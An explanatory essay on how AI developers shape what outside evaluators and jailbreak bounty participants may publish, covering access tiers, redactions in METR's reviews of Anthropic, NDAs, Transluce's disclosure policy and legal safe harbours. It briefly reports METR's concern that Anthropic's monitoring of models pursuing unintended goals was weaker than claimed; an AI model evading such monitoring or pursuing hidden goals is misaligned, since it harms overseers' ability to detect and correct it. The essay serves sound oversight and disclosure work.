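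In September, Dario Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

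Ten days later, Anthropic announced three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators may dispute them publicly. METR is in the third tier, which has employee-like access and similar publication rights, so Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. The company told Reuters that it keeps approval rights over new evaluators while they learn how its models work and the two sides build a relationship.

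Approval may be reasonable for catching mistakes, but a company can do that by commenting on a draft. Approval also lets it block an accurate report. Knowing that a review is under way partly protects readers. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, as CNA has publicly reported. If the review never appears, people will ask why, but they would find it much harder to notice if Anthropic had asked for softer wording.

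Both companies also worry that embedded evaluators could take secrets to a competitor. One measure under discussion would have the developer's employees observe evaluators as they work, but that could reveal the test cases in advance and make private interviews impossible. Another would bar evaluators from working inside two developers at once. If this applied to whole evaluation organisations, each would depend more on one developer, and nobody could compare two companies' safeguards from the inside. Applying it only to individual evaluators would protect secrets with less damage.

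### What Anthropic redacted from METR's reviews

Two METR reviews of Anthropic, neither about jailbreaks, show what redaction can and can't hide. In its October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR considered whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developer didn't intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause one. It was much less convinced by the company's safeguards and training. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

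A section heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* accurately summarises METR's review as questioning Anthropic's methods while affirming that the risk is low. Someone who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic would probably rate the safeguards more highly than METR did.

The November review examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had about 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviewed employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

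Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, disclose that they relied on redacted material, and include a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR wrote that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal, according to a German translation of its summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

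Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitted that the company had "redacted a lot" and made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he explained that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. He said METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions.

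The finding that Anthropic's risk report understated the acceleration supports him on that point, because it must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. The main estimate is weaker evidence of independence, because news of fast progress can also attract investors. Because of the redactions, readers also have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement, since METR has less to gain, but nobody else can find METR's mistakes.

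A jailbreak review should need fewer redactions than a review of why a company's research is speeding up, because a count of jailbreaks reveals much less about the company's methods.

### What bounty hunters may say

Anthropic's bounty for universal jailbreaks has much stricter rules. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. According to Anthropic, they may tell people that the programme exists and that they took part. They need the company's permission to disclose any jailbreak, even one it has fixed, or anything about the test questions, classifiers or models. Anthropic alone decides which reports earn a reward, and it may publish any data participants submit.

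If Anthropic announces that a bounty produced no universal jailbreak, a participant who believes Anthropic wrongly rejected theirs can't publish the report, the questions it answered or the reason for the rejection. Participants' silence is therefore no evidence that they agree with an announcement. In the first Constitutional Classifiers bounty, Anthropic disclosed that it had excluded a report that relied on a software error. Under terms like these, readers would have had no other way to learn about the exclusion.

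Anthropic has good reasons to keep test questions and working jailbreaks secret, and attackers might adapt even a patched jailbreak or use it on another company's model. But these reasons don't explain why a participant shouldn't be able to say, "I submitted a report that I believe met the rules, and Anthropic rejected it." An outside expert could then read the disputed report in confidence and publish a verdict without describing the technique.

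### AEF-1 and Transluce's disclosure policy

Evaluators have started to set their own conditions for independent outside evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a minimum standard, AEF-1, which requires evaluators to publish and follow a policy for disclosing the vulnerabilities they find (requirement 5.4). The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit, is one example.

Transluce generally tells the developer about a serious security vulnerability before it tells the public. If the system is already in public use, Transluce generally tells the public within 60 days, unless it agrees to an extension with a developer that is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. Universal jailbreaks can fall under this rule. Transluce treats most other weaknesses in safeguards as "behavioral flaws" and decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing.

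A deadline stops a developer from delaying bad news indefinitely by promising a fix. Transluce's policy also allows it to withhold dangerous details and to keep some attack prompts private so that it can later use them to test the fix.

But the policy makes an exception for binding agreements. If Transluce signs a confidentiality contract in return for special access, the contract may override the 60-day limit, although Transluce promises to follow the spirit of its policy as far as it can. Reuters saw a contract that lets a developer bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, according to the Indian Express. To judge whether an evaluator can publish freely, readers therefore need to know the terms of its contract as well as its policy, but Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees such contracts.

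### Legal protection for uninvited testers

Researchers who test a public product without an invitation have to agree only to its terms of service, but those terms may forbid jailbreak tests. The developer can close a researcher's account and might sue. Such terms already limit what outsiders publish. They are part of the reason MLCommons left closed models out of its jailbreak benchmark.

Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop where experts called for legal safe harbours to protect outside evaluators who act in good faith. Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to provide these safe harbours, but only for people who follow established good practice. This would protect, for example, a researcher who reported a biological weapons jailbreak privately, but not one who posted working instructions online.

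A developer could promise this protection today by changing its terms, but it could withdraw the promise after an embarrassing result. A law would be more dependable, particularly if a court decided what counted as good faith. Protection from lawsuits wouldn't stop a developer from closing accounts, so researchers would need a separate right to keep testing. Transluce puts some pressure on developers through its policy, which allows it to publish without advance warning if a developer offers no safe harbour or has a record of retaliating against researchers.

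### What developers can reasonably withhold

Developers have three good reasons to control what outsiders publish: security, trade secrets and the risk that some test results could help people cause harm. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI with support from Google, sets out the security risks of different kinds of outside access and controls that could reduce them. UK AISI summarises a Canadian government institute's proposal that evaluators be as open as possible about their aims and methods while withholding details such as jailbreak techniques.

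These reasons justify secrecy about particular details, and each leaves plenty to publish:

| Reason for secrecy | What the developer could withhold | What the evaluator could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Login details, internal system designs and weaknesses that aren't yet fixed | That a serious weakness exists, and the full finding once it is fixed or a deadline passes |
| Trade secrets | Model designs, training methods and research plans | Its conclusions, its confidence in them, and whether they depend on redacted evidence |
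| Dangerous detail | Working jailbreaks, harmful answers and private test questions | The number and severity of jailbreaks, the hours spent and the rule for success |

The developer and evaluator could agree on such categories before testing starts. They will still disagree about some passages, since a fact about a classifier can be both a trade secret and the reason a jailbreak worked. METR's right to dispute a redaction publicly helps, but METR can't reveal the withheld passage to support its objection. A regulator or another neutral expert could read the passage in confidence and decide whether the redaction is justified. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, even if the public sees only a redacted version.

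A developer could be justified in briefly withholding even the number of jailbreaks found while it works on a repair, because attackers who learn that one exists have more reason to keep searching. That risk doesn't justify permanent secrecy, especially if the developer has already told customers that testers found none.
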